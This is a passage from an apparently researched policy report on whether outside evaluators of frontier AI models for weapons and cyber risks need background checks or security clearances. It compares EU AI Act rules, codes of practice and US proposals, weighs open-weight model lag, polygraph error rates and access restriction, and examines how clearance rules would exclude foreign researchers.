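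OpenAI has good reasons to check the people who will see its source code. It might reasonably turn down someone who had leaked a previous employer's secrets or was about to join a competitor. But if it can reject evaluators without giving reasons, it can also keep out a researcher who has criticized it and call the decision a security matter, and outsiders would have no way to tell whether it was.

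The Defense Department's program for checking its suppliers' cybersecurity offers a better model, because the supplier under assessment doesn't decide whether an assessor passes the background investigation. AI developers could pay a separate screening firm to check evaluators against published grounds for rejection and report only whether each one passed. A rejected evaluator could then ask which ground applied and correct any mistake. The firm would need safeguards against pressure from the developer. It couldn't search intelligence records, but it could catch false credentials and serious criminal convictions.

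Confidentiality rules can interfere with evaluation even when nobody rejects a team member. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and the public evidence doesn't show who was right. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. The year before, Tlaie and Farrell had warned against letting legal protections for company secrets weaken protections for whistleblowers. An employee who knows about an unreported failure in a weapons test may be more useful to an evaluator than another week with the model, but she is unlikely to come forward if the evaluator has to tell her employer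 first.

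## What laws and codes require of outside evaluators

A developer that vets its own evaluators also chooses the standard. A law could set one standard for everybody, and the European Union has partly done so. Its AI Act lets officials appoint experts to test a company's model, and a code of practice linked to the Act describes the evaluators a developer should hire for its own tests. In both cases the evaluators need expertise, independence and good information security, but not a security clearance. The code calls for background checks only on people who might gain access to a model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model.

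### Experts whom the Commission appoints

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the office can evaluate a model to check that its developer is complying or to investigate systemic risks. These include the risk that a model helps someone make CBRN weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. They must meet the conditions for the Act's scientific panel, such as expertise in AI and independence from AI developers (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 68*).

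*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* added the practical details in July 2026. The European Commission can demand access to a model's source code, its parameters, the servers it runs on, and anything else the developer's employees can use. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record the tests.

The checks on the experts are light compared with that access. The Commission looks at whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and at any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. It also assesses whether the expert has information security protocols or can use someone else's. The expert declares any conflicts of interest and promises to protect confidential information. EU law on professional secrecy still binds the expert after the work ends. These rules don't require anyone to check the expert's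 criminal record, debts or foreign contacts.

The independence test could cause more trouble than a background check. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, presumably under a contract. If the Commission wanted SecureBio to evaluate an OpenAI model early in 2027, it would have to consider that contract. The regulation doesn't automatically disqualify an evaluator with such a contract, which is sensible, because most people who have tested unreleased models did so by working with developers.

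Under the EU procedure, a developer can object to an expert in writing, but only on the ground that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet them. A company would find it hard to remove a critic by calling her a security risk. It would also struggle to remove an expert who really was a security risk, unless she had failed to protect confidential information or her independence was in serious doubt. OpenAI, by contrast, often approves each member of an outside assessor's team.

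The regulation also covers people on the developer's side. If the Commission proposes to fine a developer, the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the documents in the case without redactions. The developer must give the Commission their names in advance. The lawyers and experts must tell the Commission if they take a job with the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document after weighing the developer's right to defend itself against the harm that disclosure would do to whoever submitted the document. That test suits trade secrets better than hazardous biology transcripts, because the people harmed by a leaked transcript might have nothing to do with the case.

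### The scientific panel

The Commission can also appoint evaluators from the Act's scientific panel, which advises the AI Office on testing methods and can alert it to systemic risks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the Commission appointed the 60-member panel on June 1, 2026.

The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) asked for people who knew about CBRN risks, cyberattacks or one of several other subjects. Candidates needed a PhD or equivalent experience, as well as a record of influential research. They couldn't work for an AI developer or have a contract with one when they applied or during their two-year term. They also had to list relevant jobs, consulting work and research funding from the previous five years, and disclose any relevant interests of their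 spouses, parents and children.

A clearance investigator would ask about some of the same things as the Commission, but to learn whether someone could pressure the candidate into giving up a secret. The Commission wants to know whether the candidate might favor a company. A virologist with large gambling debts but no ties to the AI industry would therefore show no conflict of interest on the Commission's form, although the debts would concern a clearance investigator.

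The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least four-fifths of the panel's members to come from the EU or from Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. On a panel of 60, up to 12 people could come from anywhere else. This quota is meant to ensure fair representation and doesn't depend on which governments the EU distrusts. An American biologist could join on the same terms as a Dutch one if the quota had room. In the United States, the Dutch biologist could get only a narrow, temporary authorization for classified work.

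After appointing panel members, the Commission can take "security concerns" into account, along with expertise and availability, when it assigns them tasks. The regulation gives no criteria for judging these concerns. The Commission could keep a member off a pathogen evaluation without dismissing her from the panel. This is much less drastic than revoking a clearance, but she might never learn what the concern was.

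The panel also follows a rule similar to need to know. To get information from a developer, the member leading a task must explain why it is necessary and win the support of at least a third of the panel. The AI Office then decides whether to request it. Only the leader and the contributors to that task, normally three people at most, can see the answer. They must first describe in writing how they will keep it confidential, and the office can refuse access if it foresees a risk to data security.

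Members sign a declaration of confidentiality and must follow the EU's rules on classified information. Those rules require a clearance to read anything marked EU Confidential or higher, but not to read material marked EU Restricted, the lowest level. The person's own country carries out the investigation, and the EU's institutions rely on the result. If the Dutch authorities had cleared the virologist, she wouldn't need a new investigation in each member state to read the same EU document. But her clearance wouldn't entitle her to see Italy's or Poland's national secrets, because access to those generally depends on agreements between the governments.

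An expert can therefore join the panel without a clearance but may need one later to read a particular document. This seems better than clearing all 60 members at the start, since many will work on subjects such as discrimination or measuring computing power and never need to see a state secret.

The Commission publishes the members' names, CVs and declarations of interests, so a foreign intelligence service can easily see who might test models for the EU.

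### The contract for CBRN evaluations

Contractors will probably do much of the EU's weapons testing. The European Commission's *Technical Assistance for AI Safety* invited bids for six contracts, five of them on particular systemic risks. A group led by FAR.AI, an AI safety organization, won the contract for CBRN risks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* describes the work as modeling threats, building tests and assessing advanced models. According to SecureBio (2026), the group also includes SaferAI, GovAI and Nemesys Insights, and SecureBio will develop the biological tests. SecureBio already had a contract with CAISI in the United States for similar tests.

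Contractors of this kind will hold test questions and reference answers for years, while a panel member may see only a few documents. A contract can be stricter than the regulations and require clearances for named staff or a secure building for the most hazardous files. The Commission may therefore have required clearances from the winning group even though the regulations don't.

SecureBio's two contracts also show why requiring a national clearance would be awkward. The same biologists might work for the US government one month and the EU the next, and if each required its own clearance, SecureBio might need two separate teams. A standard for handling hazardous but unclassified material would be easier to share, because neither side would have to trust the other with its state secrets.

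### The code for developers

Developers arrange most tests before a model's release, so the code matters more often than the Commission's own powers. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) contains a chapter on safety and security for the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary and is one way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. The experts who led the drafting expected the chapter's obligations to apply to only about 5 to 15 developers, according to their statement reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

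A developer that signs must have independent external evaluators test its model in addition to its own staff. "Independent external" means that the evaluator doesn't depend on the developer for money, operations or management and is free to reach its own conclusions. A qualified evaluator must also:

- know the risk in question well and have experience of testing models;
- have suitable information security protocols;
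- agree to protect the developer's commercial secrets, if the work involves any.

The code suggests ways for the testing team to demonstrate expertise, such as a PhD or three years of relevant work, but no way to demonstrate trustworthiness. The team should normally get access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and the code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most tests. The developer may not store or analyze the test questions or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission.

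In a separate part on insider threats, the code requires developers to run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased model parameters or the systems that protect them. Developers must also give outside evaluators adequate access, but that duty is subject to the background check rule, which suggests that the drafters meant evaluators to be checked too. The code doesn't define a background check, so a developer could just call a former employer and search for criminal convictions, or do much more.

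This rule, like the access levels Charnock and colleagues proposed, depends on how much of the model's inner workings someone can access, not on how dangerous its answers are. A biologist could therefore spend four weeks questioning a model about pathogens, with its safeguards off, without triggering the rule.

The code and the Commission's regulation also leave a gap. The code's background checks apply to a developer's employees and contractors, but not to experts the Commission appoints, who could also get access to the parameters. The Commission could easily close this gap by requiring the same check for experts who need that access.

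A developer can skip external evaluation in two cases. The first is when its new model is no riskier than an existing model that counts as safe. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must have no other reason to expect more risk. The second is when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

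If the EU added a clearance to the list of qualifications, the second exception could lead to less outside testing. Few virologists who can test AI models would already have a clearance. If European clearances took anything like as long as American ones, a developer could complete its four-week search, find nobody and release its model without an outside test. To prevent this, the EU would have to change the exception when it added the requirement.

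The experts who led the drafting were more worried about a shortage of skilled people. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and they praised UK AISI for its fast recruitment and high pay. They didn't want the Commission to recruit in its usual way, because they thought many of the best candidates would then go elsewhere.

### American proposals

Under President Trump's voluntary safety accord, companies are expected to hire outside evaluators, and other proposals would give developers stronger reasons to do so. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the nonprofit SecureBio, proposes that any model the US government buys or uses first undergo an independent biological evaluation. Developers that submit their models and fix the problems found would get some protection from lawsuits. The paper also calls for standard tests so that scores can be compared across models.

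SecureBio wants companies to verify users before giving them advanced biological capabilities, but it doesn't propose any check on evaluators. This omission is strange, since a model may refuse an evaluator less often than a verified user. SecureBio may assume that an established testing organization will screen its own staff. But if Congress required evaluations, new organizations would enter the market, and some might hire almost anyone with a biology degree.

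Virginia is considering a voluntary system. SecureBio reports that a 2026 law directed a state commission to study whether groups of experts could check AI systems against safety standards and give those that pass a seal of approval. The commission could also consider how such groups should screen their own employees.

SecureBio also describes a US government attempt to restrict a model by nationality. After Anthropic publicly released its Fable model, officials worried that users could get around its safeguards. The Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to cut off foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide. The department later lifted the restrictions but kept the right to reimpose them. The order wasn't aimed at evaluators, but it shows that a rule about foreigners can also cut off Americans if a company can't quickly tell its users apart.

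Another proposal would rely on people who already work in secure facilities. The executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert is there to catch mistakes. It suggests using federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. Cleared government agencies would still make the final decision.

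These centers already work for the Defense Department and have secure buildings and, presumably, many cleared staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. The proposal suits this process because anyone who checks a classified test needs a clearance, even if no law about AI evaluators requires one. It wouldn't suit most biology tests, because their questions aren't classified and their best graders may work at foreign universities.

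### Clearances in a proposed auditing system

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profession of independent auditors who would examine whole companies as well as their models. It describes four levels of assurance, meaning how confident outsiders can be in an audit's conclusions. Its cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors could rule out | Auditors |
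|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Obvious dangers and failures, if the company is honest | One organization or a small team |
| 2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Careless safety work and selective use of results | Accredited organizations |
| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most attempts to hide problems | Several accredited organizations, not paid by the company |
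| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception by a determined company or state | Accredited auditors, probably with government involvement |

Security clearances come up only at level 4, where auditors may need them. Brundage and colleagues intend this level for uses such as checking that the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety, and they consider such audits infeasible today. A clearance could let an auditor see national security information, but Chinese officials would be unlikely to regard an inspector with an American Top Secret clearance as neutral, so each side would probably need inspectors it trusted.

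Level 1 auditors could already test for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities with some of the model's safeguards off, so here too, testers can see the most hazardous answers without being required to undergo special vetting.

Brundage and colleagues recognize that biological test questions and answer keys can be too sensitive to publish. They suggest monitored computers, on-site work at the company, legal liability for leaks, and professional penalties for auditors who mishandle information. They would also divide sensitive work among auditors so that fewer people see all of it.

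The paper proposes a formal accreditation program for auditors, with extra certificates in subjects such as biosecurity. A separate body would inspect the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, much as an American board oversees the accountants who audit public companies. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work. The paper also recommends training graduate students and professors, because there may otherwise be too few auditors without ties to the industry.

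A modest background check with published grounds for rejection would fit naturally into accreditation. The oversight body would need to hear appeals and accept records from other countries, or foreign graduate students would fail because they lack American records.

The table compares the European rules with the main proposals.

| Rule or proposal | Legal force | Competence test | Independence test | Personnel vetting |
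|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's appointed experts | Binding | Expertise in AI | Ownership, staff and recent contracts | No background check; expert needs security protocols |
| EU scientific panel | Binding | PhD or equivalent, and a research record | No job or contract with a developer | None to join; clearance for some classified documents |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Knowledge of the risk and experience of testing | No dependence on the developer | Background check for access to unreleased parameters |
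| SecureBio's proposal | None | Standard tests; no qualifications for evaluators | Outside the developer | None for evaluators; verification of users |
| Federation of American Scientists' proposal | None | Past work in AI and cybersecurity | No funding from developers | Cleared agencies make the final decision |
| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | None | Accreditation, with certificates in special subjects | Limits on shares and income; cooling-off periods | Possible clearances at level 4 |

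## How much protection vetting would add

Few of the rules and proposals for outside evaluators include a background check. Anyone who wants to add one has to defend four claims:

- Evaluators learn hazardous things that other people can't easily find out.
- Some evaluators would misuse or leak what they learn.
- Vetting would identify those evaluators or deter them.
- Other precautions wouldn't work as well.

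If any of these is false, vetting adds little. For example, even a perfect test of loyalty would not keep information from an attacker who can download a model that gives the same answers as the one being tested.

### How long evaluators stay ahead

An evaluator's transcripts are most valuable to an attacker who can't get similar answers elsewhere. That usually changes when someone releases an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. The attacker can then question that model directly.

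Most estimates from 2026 put open-weight models three to eight months behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January on its general index of capability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese open-weight model, released in June, matched a closed model from six months earlier overall and one from four months earlier on cyber tasks. CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind overall. On December 3, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the lag at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo.

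For cyberattacks, the gap between open-weight and closed models seems to depend on the length of the task. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that estimate for the newer GLM-5.3, so the gap may have stopped shrinking, although the two groups used different methods.

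The true lag could be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that it is almost twice what public tests show. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese models could slip to nine months behind. One reason is that the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips. Another is that American developers have strengthened their defenses against distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a rival's answers.

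Even so, most of these periods are similar to or shorter than the six and a half months a contractor waits on average for a first Secret clearance. If an evaluation company requested a clearance on the day a closed model came out, an open-weight model might match it before the clearance was granted.

However, the lag is an average over many test questions, so an open-weight model with the same score may still fail to give a particular dangerous answer. Users also can't learn from the model which of its answers are right, as they could from a transcript marked by an expert. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other capabilities, and none of these estimates covers biological weapons separately.

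### Unreleased models and missing safeguards

Supporters of vetting can reply that evaluators often use models that nobody can download or buy. CAISI's test results support them. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known flaw in browser software into a working attack, Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, compared with 41 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 21 percent for GLM-5.2.

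AISI counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen, and it doesn't predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps. An evaluator with access to Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 therefore had a tool that no open-weight model could replace that summer. Evaluators also get access to a model before its release, while most estimates of how far open-weight models lag count from the release date. If a developer delays release for months, its evaluators stay ahead for longer.

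Testers given access with safeguards off can also see answers that customers never see. CAISI measured the closed models' abilities with their outer filters disabled but their refusal training in place. But anyone who runs an open-weight model can avoid such filters and often remove the refusal training too. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's cyber tasks, the testers tried again a few times. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, though it didn't check whether the answers were correct.

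The reply is therefore convincing for the most capable models, but only until an open-weight model catches up with them on the relevant tests. A developer could then relax its checks on evaluators. A security clearance is less flexible because its duty of secrecy lasts for life.

### How results could spread

A malicious evaluator is only one of several ways that hazardous results could reach an attacker. The table shows how much each level of vetting would probably help. The ratings are rough judgments, since nobody has measured these effects for AI evaluators.

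| Route | Identity check | Employer's check | Government check without clearance | Clearance | Clearance with continuing assessment | Other precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious evaluator | A little | Some | Some | Some | More | Giving fewer people access; reviewing logs |
| Coerced or recruited evaluator | None | A little | A little | Some | More | Dividing the material; a safe way to report pressure |
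| Stolen login | None | None | None | None | None | Hardware keys; accounts that expire |
| Careless publication | None | None | None | None | A little | A second reader before publication |
| Misconfigured test | None | None | None | None | A little | Live monitoring; limits on internet access |
| The released model itself | None | None | None | None | None | Stronger safeguards; delaying release |

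Vetting mainly affects the first two routes. A clearance check can reveal debts or foreign ties that would make a tester easier to recruit, but it can't rule out a threat against her family two years later. Continuing assessment is more likely to detect such a threat, provided she feels safe reporting it. It might also help with carelessness, because a colleague could report someone who keeps leaving files open.

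Clearances usually come with security training and sometimes with a review before publication. Both could prevent a careless leak, but an organization can introduce them without investigating anyone's past.

Hurel and colleagues describe an August 2025 case in which attackers stole digital access tokens from a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and used them to take large amounts of customer data. Someone who stole an evaluator's login could similarly use the model she tests without ever being vetted. In another case they describe, a contractor for Anthropic left a folder open to the public. It contained guidance on which websites to use in training Anthropic's AI, and nobody is known to have misused it.

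The July 2026 incident at UK AISI was a misconfigured test, and the staff who set it up apparently meant no harm. The last route does not require a leak, because a developer may release a model after its evaluators miss a danger. Vetting could make such a miss more likely if it excluded the one specialist who would have noticed the danger.

There is little public evidence about how often evaluators would deliberately misuse results, but malicious evaluators are probably very rare. The case for vetting therefore depends partly on how well vetting could identify them.

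### Screening for rare insiders

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a report by the US National Research Council, studied lie detector tests for staff at the Energy Department, whose nuclear experts later tested Claude. It works through this problem using a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies.

A polygraph records physical reactions, such as changes in heart rate, while someone answers questions. The committee assumed an "accuracy index" of 0.90, which it thought was higher than real polygraphs would achieve. An index of 0.90 means roughly that if an examiner tested one spy and one loyal employee chosen at random, the spy would look more deceptive nine times out of ten.

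The agency then has to choose a threshold, or how suspicious a result must look before someone fails. The committee showed two settings:

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Loyal employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Set to avoid false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

At the first setting, only about one in 200 people who fail is a spy. The second setting produces far fewer false accusations but misses eight of the ten spies. It classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly, but declaring everyone loyal without a test would be correct for 99.9 percent.

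The number of mistakes depends on the test's accuracy, the threshold and the proportion of spies. An agency can choose the threshold and perhaps improve the accuracy, but spies remain rare. In the example, there are 999 loyal employees for every spy, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

Suppose one of 500 AI evaluators is malicious. At the first setting, a test like the committee's would have an 80 percent chance of catching that person, but about 80 loyal evaluators would also fail. At the second setting, only about two loyal evaluators would fail, but the chance of catching the malicious one would drop to 20 percent. Losing 80 people would seriously worsen the field's shortage of specialists.

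The committee concluded that the polygraph wasn't accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen employees. In 2006 the Energy Department began requiring a specific cause for polygraph screening, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Other agencies still use the polygraph. Defense News reports that the Pentagon is modernizing its polygraph interviews and has studied AI tools that look for deception in speech and faces. David Markowitz, who studies deception at Michigan State University, told the outlet that neither people nor AI systems have reliable cues for detecting lies.

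### How a background investigation differs

A clearance investigation mostly looks for facts that someone can check. An investigator can call a university to find out whether an applicant invented her doctorate, while a polygraph examiner who sees her pulse rise can't tell whether she is lying or frightened. The applicant can also dispute or explain what the investigator finds. But investigators still have to use facts about her past to predict what she will do, and most people with debts, for example, never sell secrets.

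Investigations also have a threshold, even if nobody expresses it as a number. If officials refused 2 percent of the committee's 10,000 employees, about their usual rate, they would turn away 200 people. Nobody knows how many of the ten spies an investigation would find, but even if all ten were among those refused, the other 190 would not be spies. Some of those 190 refusals might still be justified, because officials also refuse people who lie on the forms or can't be trusted to follow rules.

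The committee counted background investigations among the alternatives to the polygraph and said that no alternative had yet outperformed it. There was little good research on any of these methods, so this doesn't show that investigations are as poor as the polygraph. The National Research Council called the evidence on the polygraph itself "scanty and scientifically weak". A government therefore can't use the table to calculate how many malicious evaluators a clearance would stop.

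Using two checks in succession could work better than either alone. Suppose all 1,606 people who failed the sensitive polygraph then had a background investigation that was just as accurate and made its mistakes independently. About six spies and 256 loyal employees would fail both checks, so there would be far fewer false alarms, but two more spies would be missed. The committee thought there were good theoretical reasons to combine methods but found no serious studies of doing so. The mistakes also might not be independent, since someone who had trained for espionage could have prepared for both checks.

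The FBI's check on pathogen workers avoids some of this uncertainty because it looks only for specific disqualifying facts, but a malicious evaluator with a clean record would pass it.

### Leaks by people with clearances

Some people with clearances have done serious damage. Aldrich Ames, an officer at the Central Intelligence Agency, sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994, and passed two polygraph tests during that time. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, gave journalists a large number of secret documents in 2013. Jack Teixeira, a young member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents in an online chat group and received a 15-year prison sentence in 2024. Bruce Ivins, who also had a clearance, is another example if the FBI was right that he sent the anthrax letters.

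Their motives differed. Ames wanted money, which clearance investigators know to look for. Snowden said he wanted to expose government surveillance, and Teixeira seems to have wanted to impress his friends. A review of Teixeira's finances would have been little help, but his supervisors had noticed him looking at intelligence his job didn't require and failed to stop him. Enforcing the need-to-know rule might have limited the damage.

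These cases show that vetting can fail, but not how often. Most people with clearances never cause a scandal. Failures are also easier to see than successes, because nobody can identify which rejected applicants would have leaked secrets.

AI evaluators might be particularly tempted to leak to warn the public. An evaluator who believes that a company is hiding a dangerous result could send the transcript to a newspaper, which might publish too much of it. She could have a flawless record and a strong sense of public duty, so giving her a trusted official to complain to would probably protect the transcript better than investigating her past.

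### Whether vetting deters people

Vetting can also act as a deterrent. The National Research Council's committee thought polygraph programs probably deterred some violations, discouraged some people who posed a security risk from applying and prompted some employees to confess. It based this view on reports from the field and indirect scientific evidence, so the size of the effect is unclear.

These benefits depend on people believing that the test works, so even a poor polygraph can provide some deterrence. But a well-prepared spy may know that the test is poor. The committee worried that such people, the ones an agency most wants to catch, could learn to control their physical reactions.

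A background investigation doesn't have that weakness, and evaluators would take the consequences of breaching a clearance seriously. A person who leaks classified information can go to prison and will probably never work with secrets again, while an evaluator who leaks hazardous but unclassified material may face only a lawsuit from the developer. Both threats would discourage someone who likes to gossip, but neither is likely to stop someone already willing to carry out a mass killing.

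Deterrence affects honest people too. The committee warned that skilled employees might leave because they feared failing the polygraph despite telling the truth. It also warned that too much faith in the test could lead agencies to relax their other precautions. An AI developer could make the same mistake by giving an evaluator open-ended access from home because she has a clearance.

### What other precautions can do

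Restricting access can protect information more effectively than screening. If one in 1,000 evaluators is malicious, as in the committee's example, and 40 people can read all of a project's results, the chance that at least one of them is malicious is about 3.9 percent.

A screening test that caught 80 percent of malicious people would reduce this chance to about 0.8 percent. At the committee's error rate, it would also exclude about six of the loyal evaluators. If the project instead let only four people read everything and didn't screen them, the chance would be about 0.4 percent. Screening those four as well would reduce it to about 0.08 percent.

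Nobody knows the real proportion of malicious evaluators, but restricting access would still do better in this comparison if that proportion were much higher or lower. However, four people might miss something that a larger group would notice, and the project might need specialists in a dozen subjects. Many of the people without access could still do useful work, such as writing harmless questions or grading answers without knowing which model produced them.

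Vetting is hardest to replace for those last four people, because they will remember the answers after their access ends. Checking four people carefully is also much cheaper than checking 40, and managers can spend more time getting to know each one. Other precautions would therefore work as well as vetting for most of a testing team, but probably not for the few people who see the worst results.

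### Nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber testing

The case for vetting also depends on the weapon, because some information stays dangerous for longer and some has other protection.

| Field | Who can judge the answers | How long a leak is likely to matter | Where vetting would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Staff with access to weapons secrets | Possibly decades | People who compare answers with secret designs |
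| Biological | Scientists in many countries, mostly without clearances | Unclear, but possibly many years | People who see expert-marked transcripts of dangerous work |
| Chemical | Chemists in universities and industry | Unclear, because there is little public evidence | People who see working methods for making weapons |
| Cyber | A large number of security researchers | Often months, or until someone fixes the flaw | People who use models well ahead of any public one |

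The case for requiring a clearance is strongest for people who test models for nuclear weapons capabilities. The law on Restricted Data already requires one for anyone who reads nuclear weapons secrets, and some of a model's answers can be checked only against those secrets. Open-weight models weaken this secrecy less than their test scores suggest, because a model might produce several plausible designs but can't confirm which ones the government knows to work. A cleared evaluator could reveal that with one careless remark. Governments can also prevent an attack by controlling plutonium and highly enriched uranium.

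Biology has fewer of these barriers. Most of the relevant knowledge is unclassified, and an attacker might need much less equipment than a nuclear program would. Some pathogens spread from person to person, so a small release could become a disaster. If an evaluator leaked a new, workable way to alter a virus, it could remain dangerous until doctors had a vaccine or treatment, which would take longer to develop than a software fix.

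But biology evaluators may have less exclusive knowledge than this suggests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models now do better than PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. A leaked transcript adds little if released models give the same help, but it could add a great deal if their safeguards block that help or if the evaluator's model has produced an original idea. A background check seems reasonable for the small group who see such material. A clearance would involve a deeper investigation, but the extra protection is hard to estimate, and evaluators usually don't need state secrets to do their work.

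Chemistry is harder to assess because AISI's summary combines it with biology and the DualChem questions left out explicitly harmful requests. Chemical weapons don't multiply or spread like an infection, so an attacker has to make or steal the full amount needed, and suppliers may notice an unusual order for the ingredients. This makes a leak somewhat less worrying than one about a contagious virus, but a tested method for making a nerve agent would still deserve strict protection. The public evidence is too limited to show that chemistry evaluators need clearances in general.

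Ordinary results lose their value fastest in cyber testing. Once a company fixes a software flaw, an attack that uses it works only on computers that haven't been updated. Open-weight models also catch up with the tested models within months, and many people already have the skills to test them. An identity check and good technical controls would be enough for most of this work. An evaluator who tests attacks against secret government systems needs a clearance to work with those systems, whichever model she uses.

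The most capable unreleased models are different because a foreign intelligence service might want to use them as well as read the test results. It could try to recruit an evaluator, which a background check might help prevent. It could also try to steal her password, and even a Top Secret clearance would not make that harder.

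## Who a clearance rule would exclude

A clearance requirement would exclude many testers whom nobody suspects of anything. Some aren't citizens, and some work for organizations that can't sponsor them. Others would refuse the terms or get their clearances only after the test had ended. How many would be lost depends on who the testers are, and there seems to be no published count of them.

### How many experts are foreign

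Non-citizens can't get an American clearance, and a Limited Access Authorization is too narrow to replace one. The nearest figures on how many people this affects come from surveys of the whole American science and technology workforce. Axios' *Foreign-born STEM talent remains key to U.S. research* (2024) gives these shares for 2021:

| People working in the United States | Foreign-born |
|---|---|
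| All science and technology workers | 19% |
| Scientists and engineers with doctorates | 43% |
| Computer and mathematical scientists with doctorates | About 58% |

The 58 percent figure is the closest match for AI researchers, although it also covers statisticians and others who have never worked on AI. Biosecurity has no separate row, so the best substitute is the 43 percent figure for all doctorate holders. Many cybersecurity specialists don't have a doctorate, so the 19 percent figure may be closer for them, but it also covers people in very different jobs.

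Foreign birth doesn't disqualify anyone, because naturalized citizens can get clearances. AAU, an association of American research universities, cites a 2022 finding that more than half of the people with science and technology doctorates working in defense-related industries were foreign-born. Not all of those jobs need a clearance, but many of the people in them have presumably become citizens. The share of AI researchers in the United States whom a clearance rule would bar is therefore lower than 58 percent, and could be much lower.

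The rule would affect younger researchers most. Of 44,450 people on temporary visas who graduated from American universities between 2017 and 2019, 32,650 were still in the country in 2023, according to AAU. Few of them could have become citizens by then, since immigrants normally need five years of permanent residence first. The workforce figures also leave out people who live abroad, such as the Dutch virologist in Rotterdam, who could test a model over the internet.

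Chinese researchers make up a large part of the pool of AI researchers. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, describe American strength in AI as built on Chinese talent. The Carnegie Endowment, their institution, looked at about 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers accepted at a leading AI conference. According to Military Times, 87 percent were still in the United States in 2025. People who have stayed that long are unlikely to be on a quick espionage mission, but some will still be Chinese citizens, and a clearance rule would bar them regardless of their record.

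Fewer newcomers are replacing them. Of the authors at the same conference who had studied in China, about 30 percent were still there in 2019 and up to 68 percent in 2025, according to a count by The Economist that Military Times also cites. The *Washington Update* of FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, reports that international enrollment in science and engineering at American institutions fell 9 percent between 2024 and 2025, mostly because fewer Indian students came for master's degrees. The 2021 figures may therefore overstate the foreign share of the people who will test models in a few years.

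### Screening researchers for ties to China

The US government already screens some academics for foreign ties without giving them security clearances. The Pentagon pays universities for "fundamental research", which scientists may publish, and it is supposed to check what each researcher discloses about outside money and employers. An inspector general found in May 2025 that two people were overseeing more than 27,000 awards. About 80 percent of the Air Force transactions in the inspector's sample lacked documents that could reveal a problematic relationship. In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered officials to find software that could do more of the screening.

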